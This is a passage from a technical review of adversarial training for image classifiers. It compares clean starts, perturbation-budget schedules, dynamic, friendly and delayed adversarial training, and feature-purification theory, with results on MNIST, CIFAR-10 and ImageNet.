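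Ye and colleagues adversarially trained a network four times as wide as the narrow one, then gradually removed filters until it was equally narrow. The pruned network had a clean accuracy of 96.22% and a robust accuracy of 89.41%. Weights that make the narrow network robust therefore exist, but training from random weights failed to find them. This contradicts Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the narrow network lacked the capacity for robustness. Giving it the larger network's initial weights did not solve the problem, so the improvement came from the training rather than the initial weights.

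Mądry and colleagues observed that robustness requires much larger networks than ordinary accuracy does, and attributed this to the more complicated decision boundary that a robust classifier needs. But for the smallest networks, at least part of the extra size seems to help training find a solution that a smaller network could also represent.

### Scattered gradients late in training

A large budget also makes the end of training harder, because the slope of the loss can change sharply when the weights barely move. In the one-weight example, the worst input jumps from 1 − ε to 1 + ε as θ passes through zero, so the slope jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2. At ε = 0.6, it goes from 0.2 to 0.8.

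Liu and colleagues derived a general bound on such jumps. For two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and a loss that is smooth without an attack, the gradients of the worst-case loss satisfy

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\ \le\ L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

The constant *L*θθ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and *L*θx limits how fast it changes with the input. As θ₁ and θ₂ approach each other, the *L*θθ term vanishes, but the ε term remains because two inputs within the budget can be up to 2ε apart. The gradient can therefore change abruptly between almost identical networks. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

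In experiments on CIFAR-10, the gradient was close to zero during the last 2,000 updates of ordinary training. In adversarial training it was larger, and it increased with the perturbation budget, so the weights had not settled when training ended. To check the cause, the researchers moved the weights of trained networks a short way in two opposite directions and compared the resulting attacks. The attacks stayed almost the same along a random direction but differed sharply along the direction in which the loss curves most.

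Feng and Paudice show that this can slow training badly even in a linear model. For any number of updates *T*, they construct a training example on which the worst-case loss after *T* updates is still above a fixed positive value, whatever the constant learning rate. The example has one large input value and a huge number of tiny ones, each of which the attacker can reverse. The best weights for the tiny values are zero, but with a large learning rate, gradient descent keeps overshooting zero, and the attacker can exploit each small weight left over. If training continues forever, the loss rises again infinitely often. In ordinary training on separable data, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every update.

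The example is a worst case built for a particular *T*, so it provides little evidence about typical images. It also concerns only the speed of training, since the weights still approach the same direction from any starting point. A clean start can get a network past the early plateau, but these results provide no evidence that it removes the later scattering.

The evidence is less clear about the curvature of the loss near the end of training. Liu and colleagues found that the curvature was higher after training with larger attack budgets. Feng and Paudice tracked the curvature throughout training in four types of network on CIFAR-10. It rose at first and then tended to fall, often well below the level it stays near in ordinary training. But Feng and Paudice used a squared-error loss and computed each gradient from the full training set, whereas Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy and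 small batches. The claim that strong attacks lead to sharper solutions may therefore hold only under some training methods.

### Raising the budget gradually

If the early plateau causes the trouble, a weaker attack at the beginning should help. Liu and colleagues tested this with a perturbation schedule that raises ε from zero during a warm-up period of *D* epochs. In its linear form, the budget in epoch *d* is

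$$\varepsilon(d)=\min\Big(\varepsilon_{\max}\frac{d}{D},\ \varepsilon_{\text{target}}\Big).$$

The maximum is twice the target, so the budget reaches the target halfway through the warm-up and stays there. A second version follows a cosine curve, which rises more slowly at first.

The clearest result came from narrow networks on MNIST. The target budget was 0.4, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. That is far larger than the budgets for colour photographs, but MNIST images are nearly black and white, so a digit can remain recognisable. Networks with four or eight filters in their first layer failed to train with a constant budget, but with either schedule they trained successfully and performed almost as well as wider ones. Liu and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for the constant budget, so the comparison did not favour the schedules.

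Wider networks could also train at a constant budget, and the gains there were smaller. The table gives accuracies for single networks. Square Attack is the random-search attack from AutoAttack.

| Network and target budget | Budget during training | Clean (%) | Robust, APGD (%) | Robust, Square Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST, 0.4 | Constant | 98.44 | 84.82 | 80.42 |
| LeNet on MNIST, 0.4 | Linear increase | 98.94 | 86.09 | 82.95 |
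| VGG on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constant | 71.75 | 41.82 | 45.63 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Linear increase | 76.44 | 42.26 | 46.34 |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constant | 81.38 | 42.74 | 49.41 |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Linear increase | 81.45 | 44.31 | 50.34 |

On MNIST, repeated runs varied by about 1.5 points. The gain under APGD was smaller than this variation, while the gain under Square Attack was larger, at 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the effect depended on the architecture. For VGG, an older convolutional network, error on unaltered images fell from 28.3% to 23.6%, but robust accuracy under APGD hardly changed. ResNet18 gained 1.6 points of robust accuracy, but its accuracy on unaltered images did not improve.

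Neither CIFAR-10 network was trapped at the constant budget, so escaping a trap doesn't explain these gains. The schedule may have let VGG learn the classes from nearly unaltered images before the attack reached full strength. It also gave VGG fewer epochs against the full attack, which could by itself raise clean accuracy.

Liu and colleagues report even better figures for ensembles. They reset the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs, saved a network at the end of each period, and combined the three. The VGG ensemble had a clean error of 28.3% with a constant budget and 21.9% when the budget increased linearly in each period. For a single network, the fall from 28.3% to 23.6% is the fairer estimate of the schedule's effect, because comparing its 28.3% with the ensemble's 21.9% would also include the effect of combining networks.

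The two-layer example suggests a simpler remedy, because a higher learning rate would cancel the factor 1 − ε. In practice, the learning rate also has to suit the scattered gradients. Liu and colleagues kept the budget at 0.4 on MNIST and instead raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten epochs. With a final rate of 0.0001, the result was worse than the best one with a rising budget. At 0.0003 and 0.001, training sometimes worked well and sometimes failed to converge. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) also weakens the early attack, using half the budget in the first epochs because early gradients are small.

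### Changing the starting weights directly

A perturbation schedule changes both the attack and the weights the network has when the full attack begins. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) tested the effect of the starting weights more directly. On MNIST, networks trained from random weights failed to learn at budgets above about 0.35. However, a network adversarially trained at 0.3, then for only five more epochs at 0.4, reached 90% robust accuracy at 0.4, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3. Raising the budget from zero by 0.01 per epoch gave a similar result, 91%.

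A useful classifier therefore existed at 0.4, and whether training reached it depended on the starting weights. The exact budget at which training from random weights fails is less certain, because Liu and colleagues trained wider MNIST networks at a constant 0.4 without trouble. Their learning rate was a tenth of Shaeiri and colleagues', which may explain the different result, although Shaeiri and colleagues report that changing the learning rate, optimiser or architecture had little effect in their own tests.

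Starting from a robust network also helped on CIFAR-10. Taking a network trained at 8/255 and training it for five epochs at 16/255 raised its robust accuracy at 16/255 from 18% to 32%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 87% to 75%. Shaeiri and colleagues also tried several gradual schedules on CIFAR-10, but the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

On MNIST, an attack with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, so even good starting weights can't help. Shaeiri and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 80% at this budget for a network that had started from robust weights, but stronger attacks reduced it to between 14% and 20%. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from a weak test. The network trained at a budget of 0.4 remained robust against the same stronger attacks.

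Shaeiri and colleagues also tried starting from networks trained without attacks, and found this "ineffective" at large budgets. They give no figures, but their remark suggests that an accurate start doesn't always get a network past the plateau. One likely reason is that an attack of this size can reverse nearly everything an ordinary network relies on. The network's loss under attack is then far higher than a constant classifier's, so training can lower it most quickly by making the output constant. Singh and colleagues' clean starts succeeded on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, about 25 times smaller than 0.4, and a weaker attack leaves more of what the network has learned intact.

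## When to bring adversarial examples into training

Training can begin with unaltered images, a weaker attack or a smaller perturbation budget, and introduce the full attack later in the same run. Most experiments on this timing use CIFAR-10. They avoid a weakness of the ImageNet comparison because the network with the easier start trains for the same number of epochs as the one it is compared with, and often uses less computation.

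### Attacks made from earlier weights

An adversarial example targets a particular set of weights, and early in training those weights are far from their final values. Gupta and colleagues tested how much the early examples matter to the finished network. They adversarially trained a WideResNet-28x10 for 155 epochs with a ten-step attack at 8/255. They then used the weights from earlier epochs to create adversarial test images and ran the finished network on them. It classified the images made from early weights almost as well as unaltered ones. Images made from the weights became much more damaging around epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped and the weights began to settle. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.

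Gupta and colleagues conclude that the early examples do little for robustness, although they take as long to compute as later ones. The experiment alone doesn't establish this, since the finished network had trained on early examples of the same kind and may resist them because it learned something from them.

Adversarial examples lose much of their effect when used against a network other than the one they were made on. Gupta and colleagues attacked a robust WideResNet with a clean accuracy of 87.9%. Examples made using its own weights reduced its accuracy to 49.7%, but those made on an independently trained robust copy reduced it only to 69.4%, and those made on an ordinarily trained copy only to 86.7%. Yet a network that switches from ordinary to adversarial training starts with examples made on an ordinarily trained network, and its robust accuracy then rises quickly. The harm an example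 does to the finished network is therefore a poor measure of what an unfinished network can learn from it. A better test is to weaken or leave out the early examples and see how the finished network performs.

### How completely an early attack solves its problem

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measured how close PGD comes to solving the inner maximisation at different stages of training. They call their measure the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an unaltered image *x*⁰ and the attacked image *xᵏ* after *k* steps, it is

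$$c(x^k)=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\|_1-\big\langle x^k-x^0,\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\big\rangle.$$

FOSC is the amount by which the loss could still rise within the budget if its slopes stayed as they are. Suppose the budget is 0.03 and the loss has a slope of 2 with respect to one image value. That value contributes 0 if the attack has already raised it by 0.03, 0.06 if the attack hasn't moved it, and 0.12 if the attack has lowered it by 0.03. A total of zero across all image values means that, to a first approximation, no small allowed change would raise the loss further. A trained network misclassified test images more often when their FOSC values were lower.

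Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs with perturbations of up to 8/255. FOSC, which is lower when an attack has converged better, was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so PGD seemed to converge best while the network was still poor. They suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on, so they tried using the one-step fast gradient sign method for the first 20 epochs and PGD for the rest. The resulting network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. Attacks late in training also converged better, with FOSC below 0.1 for over 35% of examples, compared with under 30% when PGD was used throughout.

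Theory supports the idea that attacks on untrained networks converge easily. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) studied a wide two-layer network with random weights, a squared-error loss and a limit on the attack's ℓ2 norm. They proved that if this limit is small, projected gradient ascent very probably gets close to a local maximum of the loss in a polynomial number of steps. But the loss at an easily found maximum may be barely higher than at nearby points. In Liu and colleagues' random networks, for example, the attack barely raised the loss.

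The same flatness makes early FOSC values hard to interpret. The FOSC can't exceed 2ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, so if the loss hardly depends on the image, the value is near zero even for weak perturbations. The low values at epoch 10 may therefore be partly due to a flat loss rather than a strong attack. The experiment with the one-step attack doesn't have this problem, because it compares the robustness of finished networks.

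Wang and colleagues turned their finding into a method called dynamic adversarial training. In epoch *t*, PGD stops working on an image once its FOSC falls to the threshold

$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\ 0\Big).$$

With *c*max set to 0.5 and *T*′ to 100 on CIFAR-10, the threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero for the last 20 epochs. The perturbation budget stays at 8/255 throughout, and only the thoroughness of the attack changes.

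They also proved a convergence bound for the method. It assumes, among other things, that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, which a real network need not satisfy. If every attack reaches a FOSC of at most *c̄*, then over *T* updates

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta^t)\|^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\beta\,\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\bar c}{\mu}.$$

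Here σ measures the noise in the gradients, β the smoothness of the worst-case loss, and μ the strength of the concavity. The last term comes from incomplete attacks. Longer training doesn't shrink it, so the later attacks need to converge well for the weights to settle. The bound gives no reason to prefer weak attacks at the beginning.

The bound gives no reason to prefer a clean start either. The starting weights affect it only through Δ, the gap between their worst-case loss and the lowest possible one. An ordinarily trained network has a very high loss under attack, so by this standard it is a bad starting point. In the runs of Gupta and colleagues, the training loss rose almost vertically when the attacks started. If a clean start helps anyway, the reason must be something the bound leaves out, such as the features the network has already learned.

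### Examples pushed into another class

A strong attack can also push an image far past the decision boundary, into a region full of images from another class. The network then has to give different labels to inputs that it represents in almost the same way. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2020) calls this cross-over mixture and argues that it can make training fail.

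In one experiment, an eight-layer network was trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, starting with a warm-up on unaltered images. When the outputs of its seventh layer were projected onto two dimensions, unaltered images formed two separate groups, but after a 20-step PGD attack the groups overlapped heavily. Random weights did not cause the overlap, because the network had already had its warm-up. An accurate network that isn't robust has the same problem, since an attacker can easily move its inputs far past the decision boundary.

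Their remedy, friendly adversarial training, looks for the misclassified example with the lowest loss instead of the highest:

$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x',y)-\min_{k}L(\theta,x',k)\ \ge\ \rho.$$

The constraint requires the network to favor a wrong class *k* over the correct class *y* by at least a margin ρ. In practice, Zhang and colleagues run ordinary PGD and stop it τ steps after the network first misclassifies the image. If the attack never succeeds, PGD runs for all its steps, and the network trains on the strongest example it found.

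A useful side effect of this rule is that friendly adversarial training starts close to ordinary training. An untrained network with ten classes misclassifies about nine in ten images. With τ = 0, the attack on those images stops before its first step, so the network trains on them almost unaltered. As the network improves, the attack needs more steps to succeed. Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of steps rose steadily during training, with small jumps when the learning rate dropped. Training therefore moves towards the full attack one image at a time, without a preset schedule.

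The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10, with all test attacks at 8/255. Curriculum training, an earlier method, begins without adversarial examples and later increases the number of PGD steps. The C&W attack replaces the cross-entropy loss with one devised by Carlini and Wagner.

| Network | Training method | Clean (%) | Robust, 20-step PGD (%) | Robust, C&W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer network | Full attack throughout | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
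| Eight-layer network | Curriculum | 72.40 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| Eight-layer network | Dynamic | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| WideResNet | Full attack throughout | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| WideResNet | Curriculum | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| WideResNet | Dynamic | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |
| WideResNet | Friendly, trained at 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| WideResNet | Friendly, trained at 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |

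On the small network, both gradual methods raised clean accuracy by about six points, but only dynamic training also made the network more robust. On the WideResNet, curriculum training lost almost ten points of clean accuracy, and dynamic training lost about two. Friendly training at 8/255 raised clean accuracy by two points and left robustness roughly unchanged. At 16/255 it gave the highest robust accuracy in the table, with almost the same clean accuracy as training with the full attack.

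The gains under C&W are at most 1.9 points, smaller than those under PGD, so part of the apparent robustness depends on the loss the attacker uses. The WideResNet figures also come from different groups, since Zhang and colleagues copied the other methods' results from Wang and colleagues, who took the full-attack figures from Mądry and colleagues.

Friendly training, which stops the attack early, made the largest difference at large training budgets. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with the full attack, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell sharply once the training budget exceeded about 15/255 (0.06). Friendly training still gave good results above that budget, although the version with τ = 3 also got worse above about 23/255. Against the C&W attack, both kinds of training did poorly above about 19/255, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between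 C&W and the PGD examples used in training.

### Delayed adversarial training

Delayed adversarial training, which Gupta and colleagues propose, leaves out the early attacks. The network starts from random weights and trains on unaltered images until epoch *S*. After that, it trains only on images attacked with PGD. With *S* = 0, the method is the same as regular adversarial training. The method saves time because ordinary epochs take about a seventh as long as adversarial ones on their WideResNet.

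To choose *S* automatically, they track the average training loss in each epoch, *Lᵢ*, and compare it with its mean over the previous *W* epochs. Training switches when the two differ by no more than *D* per cent:

$$|L_i-\bar L_i|\ \le\ \frac{D}{100}\,\bar L_i,\qquad \bar L_i=\frac1W\sum_{j=1}^{W}L_{i-j}.$$

For example, with *D* = 5 and a recent mean of 0.20, training switches once the loss for an epoch lies between 0.19 and 0.21. The rule detects when progress in ordinary training has slowed. But it replaces one setting with two, *W* and *D*, and Gupta and colleagues tuned both by experiment.

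The comparison used the same number of epochs for both methods. In the table, robust accuracy is accuracy under ten steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, or 40 steps with a limit of 0.3 for MNIST. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Early stopping ends a run after the first learning-rate drop, once the loss on unaltered test images levels off.

| Network and data | Regular: clean / robust (%) | Delayed: clean / robust (%) | Hours: regular / delayed |
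|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.8 / 48.5 | 87.9 / 49.7 | 14.7 / 7.8 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, early stopping | 87.1 / 49.2 | 87.9 / 53.6 | 10.9 / 4.1 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 75.2 / 41.0 | 74.4 / 41.1 | 6.8 / 3.7 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, early stopping | 73.2 / 42.3 | 72.2 / 41.6 | 5.0 / 1.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 73.8 / 37.0 | 72.8 / 40.4 | 2.5 / 1.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, early stopping | 71.0 / 40.6 | 69.9 / 41.1 | 1.9 / 0.9 |
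| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 44.2 / 15.2 | 46.6 / 15.2 | 6.9 / 4.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 44.7 / 14.2 | 46.7 / 14.2 | 2.6 / 1.4 |
| Small network, MNIST | 98.2 / 91.4 | 98.2 / 91.9 | 2.2 / 1.9 |

Gupta and colleagues report a saving of up to a factor of 2.5. The hours in the table give 1.9 for the full-length WideResNet runs and 2.7 when both runs stop early.

Given the training times and how long ordinary and adversarial epochs take, the WideResNet must have switched to adversarial training at about epoch 85, shortly before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. With early stopping, it trained against the attack for only about 30 epochs, compared with about 115 in the regular run.

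These runs address the main doubt about the ImageNet comparison, which is that the clean start had extra training. With a ten-step attack, each adversarial epoch takes eleven forward-and-backward passes per image, so 155 epochs of adversarial training take 1,705 passes. A run that trains on clean images and switches to adversarial training at epoch 85 takes about 855. It reached similar or better robust accuracy with half the computation, so extra training can't explain the result. With 155 epochs, ordinary training can replace more than half of the adversarial epochs with little or no loss of robust accuracy.

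It is less clear that starting with clean examples produces a better network. On ResNet-18, delaying the attack raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points in the full-length runs but by only 0.5 points with early stopping. Stopping regular adversarial training early, without any delay, raised it by 3.6 points. The delayed run may therefore have done better mainly because it had less time to overfit to adversarial examples. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues report that on the WideResNet, after the switch to adversarial examples, the delayed run had a higher training loss than the regular one but also a higher test accuracy.

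The WideResNet doesn't fit this explanation so well. Delaying the attack helped it more with early stopping (4.4 points) than without (1.2 points). With early stopping, the delay also raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, from 47.4% to 51.2%. Runs from different random weights gave similar results, and in a training schedule about half as long, the delayed run was almost two points more robust. For ResNet-50, delaying the attack raised robust accuracy by 0.1 points without early stopping and lowered it by 0.7 points with it, both within the sampling error of 10,000 test images.

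### Switching too late

Delaying adversarial examples helps only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, Gupta and colleagues found that switching to them after the first learning-rate drop gave lower clean and robust accuracy than switching earlier. They argue that a low learning rate makes the weights converge and prevents the network from adapting to adversarial examples, so they advise against training the network to full convergence first.

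An independent rerun gave a less favourable result than the original experiments. In *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation*, Gong (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and introduced adversarial examples after epoch 100. This delayed run took 307 minutes, compared with 563 for regular adversarial training, and had almost the same clean accuracy (86.8% compared with 86.6%). But its robust accuracy was lower, at 43.1% compared with 46.3%. Early stopping narrowed this gap from 3.2 points to 1.4.

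The timing of the switch may explain this loss. In Gong's general schedule, the learning rate first drops at epoch 60, from 0.1 to 0.02. If the delayed run followed that schedule, it switched 40 epochs after the drop, which Gupta and colleagues warn against. The strength of the baseline may matter too, because a weak baseline is easier to match. Gong's regular ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 86.6% and a robust accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 75.2% and 41.0% in the original experiments.

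A late switch also leaves less time for adversarial training, whatever the learning rate. This could explain a result from object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. In *FROD*, Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023) started from a robust backbone, trained a detector on unaltered images and then switched to a one-step attack. In runs of 50 epochs, moving the switch from epoch 2 towards epoch 35 made the detector more robust, but moving it further, which left fewer than 15 epochs for the attack, made it less robust. They settled on epoch 30 because waiting longer added little. Their backbone was already robust, so this result shows the effect of timing but not the effect of a clean start.

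*A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) does the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues advise. It takes a network that has finished ordinary training and fine-tunes it on adversarial examples with a new learning-rate schedule, "slow start, fast decay". The rate starts low so that the network doesn't abruptly lose what it has learned about unaltered images. It then rises smoothly over the first few epochs to speed up learning, and falls quickly before the network has much time to overfit.

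The two positions are easier to reconcile if the obstacle is the learning rate, not convergence itself. When Gupta and colleagues switched to adversarial examples late in training on CIFAR-10, the learning rate had already dropped by a factor of ten and would only fall further. In "slow start, fast decay", the rate rises again after the switch, so even a converged network can move away from its old weights. Singh and colleagues' ImageNet results support this reading. Their standard models had also finished ordinary training, and a separate run of adversarial training with its own learning rate made them robust.

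The exploding gradients in Mo and colleagues' pretrained ViT-B suggest that the learning rate may still need to start low to keep training stable during the first attacks. It may then need to rise enough to let the network change. A direct test would start each run from the same converged network, use the same number of adversarial epochs, and vary only the learning rate after the switch to adversarial training.

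Even with a suitable learning rate, a short adversarial phase may leave a network less robust than it could be. Singh and colleagues' clean-start networks kept gaining robustness well beyond 50 epochs. Gong's delayed run, with 100 adversarial epochs instead of 200, also ended up less robust than the full run. Gupta and colleagues found that short adversarial phases did as well as long ones on CIFAR-10, but long adversarial training can also cause overfitting on that dataset, which would hide the benefit of more adversarial epochs.

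### Reaching large budgets in stages

An abrupt switch from clean images to the full attack is riskier at large budgets. The networks of Shaeiri and colleagues reached a budget of 0.4 on MNIST only when they started from weights trained at 0.3 or raised the budget in small steps. To see why the starting weights mattered, they measured the worst-case loss along the straight line from the starting weights θ₀ to the final weights θ₁:

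$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

For random starting weights, the loss along this line was convex at small budgets but not at large ones. Where the loss isn't convex, gradient descent may have no steady downhill path to a good solution. For weights already trained with a budget of 0.3, the loss under a larger budget was close to convex.

Shaeiri and colleagues also measured the loss at the old budget of 0.3 along the line from the robust weights. The loss stayed low and fell slightly, so every network on the line still withstood the weaker attack. This suggests that training at 0.4 searched only among networks that were already robust at 0.3, which would explain why five epochs were enough. The evidence is limited, because gradient descent doesn't follow a straight line, and a single line covers little of a space with so many dimensions.

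On CIFAR-10, Shaeiri and colleagues also tried raising the budget from 8/255 straight to 32/255, again with five epochs of further training. This hurt performance much more than the step from 8/255 to 16/255 did.

| Training budget | Clean (%) | Robust at 8/255 (%) | Robust at 16/255 (%) | Robust at 32/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
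| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

The jump to 16/255 made the network more robust at all three budgets. The jump to 32/255 improved robustness only at the two larger budgets, and it left the network misclassifying two thirds of unaltered images. Since robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, that network's robust accuracy can't be higher than about one third at any budget. Starting from a robust network made training at 32/255 possible, but it didn't preserve the network's original accuracy.

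Starting with weak attacks seems to matter less at small perturbation budgets. Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison on the eight-layer network at budgets between 2/255 and 8/255, and the advantage of weak early attacks shrank as the budget decreased. They attribute this to the inner problem being easier to solve at smaller budgets.

Liu and colleagues' results for VGG and ResNet18 show that the benefit also varies with the architecture, even at the same budget. The size of the benefit is unclear for vision transformers, because Debenedetti and colleagues' ImageNet runs differed from the shorter random-start runs in other ways besides the gradual increase.

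## What clean training gives adversarial training to work with

An accurate start gets a network past the plateau at initialisation. Any further benefit depends on how many of the network's features, the patterns in an image that its units respond to, adversarial training can keep. It only has to refine features that are nearly right, but it has to replace many of those that an attacker can easily reverse. An accurate start therefore helps less when the network relies on such features.

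### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that ordinary training gets most of each feature right. Their proof uses sparse coding, a simplified model of images in which every input has the form

$$x=Mz+\xi.$$

The columns of the matrix *M* are *d* basic patterns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The list *z* gives the strength of each pattern in the input. Only about *k* of its *d* entries are nonzero, and *k* is smaller than √*d*. The last term, ξ, is random noise. The sign of a weighted sum of the entries of *z* determines which of two classes the input belongs to. The weights, *w*\*, are all of similar size, so every pattern affects the label.

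The network has two layers, but training changes only the first. Each unit compares the input with its weight vector and outputs zero unless the match exceeds a threshold, which filters out weak signals.

The theorem on ordinary training starts from random weights. Given enough training images, the network classifies almost all unaltered inputs correctly, but a small perturbation makes it misclassify almost all of them. Unlimited data and much longer training don't fix this. Many units end up with weights of the form

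$$w_i\approx\Theta(1)\,M_j+\sum_{j'\neq j}\Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)w^{*}_{j'}M_{j'}.$$

A unit that has found one pattern, *Mⱼ*, responds to it with strength Θ(1), which doesn't shrink as *d* grows. It also responds very slightly to all the other patterns, with strength Θ(*k*/*d*), which shrinks in proportion to *k*/*d*. Allen-Zhu and Li call these slight responses a dense mixture.

The theorem on adversarial training starts from these clean-trained weights and limits the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to slightly less than 1/√*k*. Adversarial training then makes the network robust on almost all inputs, and the sum of the squared changes in the weights is a vanishing fraction of the sum of their squares. If training uses a one-step gradient attack, the network can withstand every perturbation of the permitted size, though one-step training doesn't guarantee this in real networks.

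The mixture forms because each update moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the correct label on average. The sum of all the patterns, weighted by *w*\*, always correlates with the label in this way, so every update adds a little of that sum to every unit. This would happen even if the units started out as pure patterns. Ordinary training doesn't remove the mixture afterwards, because the mixture hardly affects the output on unaltered inputs.

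A unit's mixture of patterns can be harmless on clean inputs and still dangerous. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the mixture has length *c* and is spread evenly over 10,000 patterns, so that each pattern has a weight of *c*/100. A typical clean input of length 1 might contain 25 patterns, each with a strength of +0.2 or −0.2. Each one moves the mixture's output up or down by 0.002*c*, and most of these changes cancel out, leaving about 0.01*c*.

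An attacker can instead add a small amount of each of the 10,000 patterns, with signs chosen so that they all push the same way. A perturbation of length 0.5 along the mixture changes the strength of each pattern by only 0.005, but it moves the mixture's output by 0.5*c*, fifty times as much as the clean input does. This perturbation exceeds the theorem's limit, but one of length 0.1 would still have ten times the clean input's effect. The mixture points in roughly the same direction in every unit, so the effects add up across the network. They also carry over to other networks trained on the same data, which helps explain why adversarial examples made for one network often work on another.

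### How far the weights move in real networks

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same pattern in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and in ResNet-34, both trained on CIFAR-10. They compared weight vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign:

$$\theta(w,w')=\frac{|\langle w,w'\rangle|}{\|w\|_2\,\|w'\|_2}.$$

Allen-Zhu and Li score the similarity of two weight vectors from 0, when they are at right angles, to 1, when they lie along the same line. As rough thresholds, they suggest at least 0.8 for similar weights and at most 0.2 for dissimilar ones. For most units, the weights after ordinary training were similar to those after the adversarial training that followed, but neither resembled the initial random weights. Before adversarial training, a ResNet-34 had clean accuracy above 80% and robust accuracy of 0%. Afterwards, its clean accuracy was above 65%, and its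 robust accuracy against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1 was above 42%.

Even a similarity of 0.8 allows a large change. At that similarity, a new weight vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to the old one. In the theorem, by contrast, the change approaches zero.

The design of the ResNet-34 experiment also favours similar weights. Allen-Zhu and Li studied one layer at a time. They first trained the whole network adversarially for 50 epochs, froze the layers before the chosen one, and gave the remaining layers new random weights. They then trained those layers for 50 epochs without attacks, then with attacks. The earlier layers were therefore already robust, which they would not be after ordinary clean training. The last stage ended once its accuracy matched that of the first, usually in fewer than 50 epochs, because longer training could change individual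 units too much. The experiment shows that a small change can restore robustness, but it doesn't show how far the weights of a whole network move in a full run.

A separate test on CIFAR-10 supports the idea that the vulnerable part is dense. Allen-Zhu and Li tried to rebuild adversarial perturbations from as few robust features as possible. Perturbations made for ordinarily trained networks took more features to rebuild than those made for robust networks.

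### Does a random start reach the same features?

The theorem on adversarial training covers only networks that have already been trained on clean data. Allen-Zhu and Li chose this starting point partly for convenience, because two networks can do the same thing with very different weights, which makes it hard to compare networks that started from different random weights. They expect adversarial training from random weights to avoid forming the mixtures, but they don't prove it.

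Measurements with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 suggest that both starting points lead to about the same robustness. They cover four attacks, each used in both training and testing. The ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 93.9% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% against all four.

| Attack | Random start: clean / robust (%) | Clean start: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 82.3 / 61.4 | 83.9 / 61.9 |
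| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.6 / 45.7 | 73.7 / 46.0 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 78.3 / 59.8 | 79.2 / 60.0 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 64.3 / 42.3 | 65.5 / 42.2 |

The robust accuracies differ by at most half a point, which is within the sampling error of 10,000 test images. Clean accuracy was 0.9 to 2.1 points higher with the clean start, but that network also received extra training. Feature purification can therefore explain why a clean start is good enough, because ordinary training has already learned most of what the robust network needs. It doesn't explain why a clean start would produce a more robust network than a random start, as it did in Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch ImageNet runs.

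In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) reach a related result without following the training process, by asking which networks have the lowest possible loss in a similar sparse-coding model. Many networks come close to the lowest clean loss, including ones whose units mix several patterns. But in a network close to the lowest adversarial loss, nearly every unit responds to at most one pattern. An attacker can then affect the output only through patterns present in the image, while mixed units let absent patterns affect it too.

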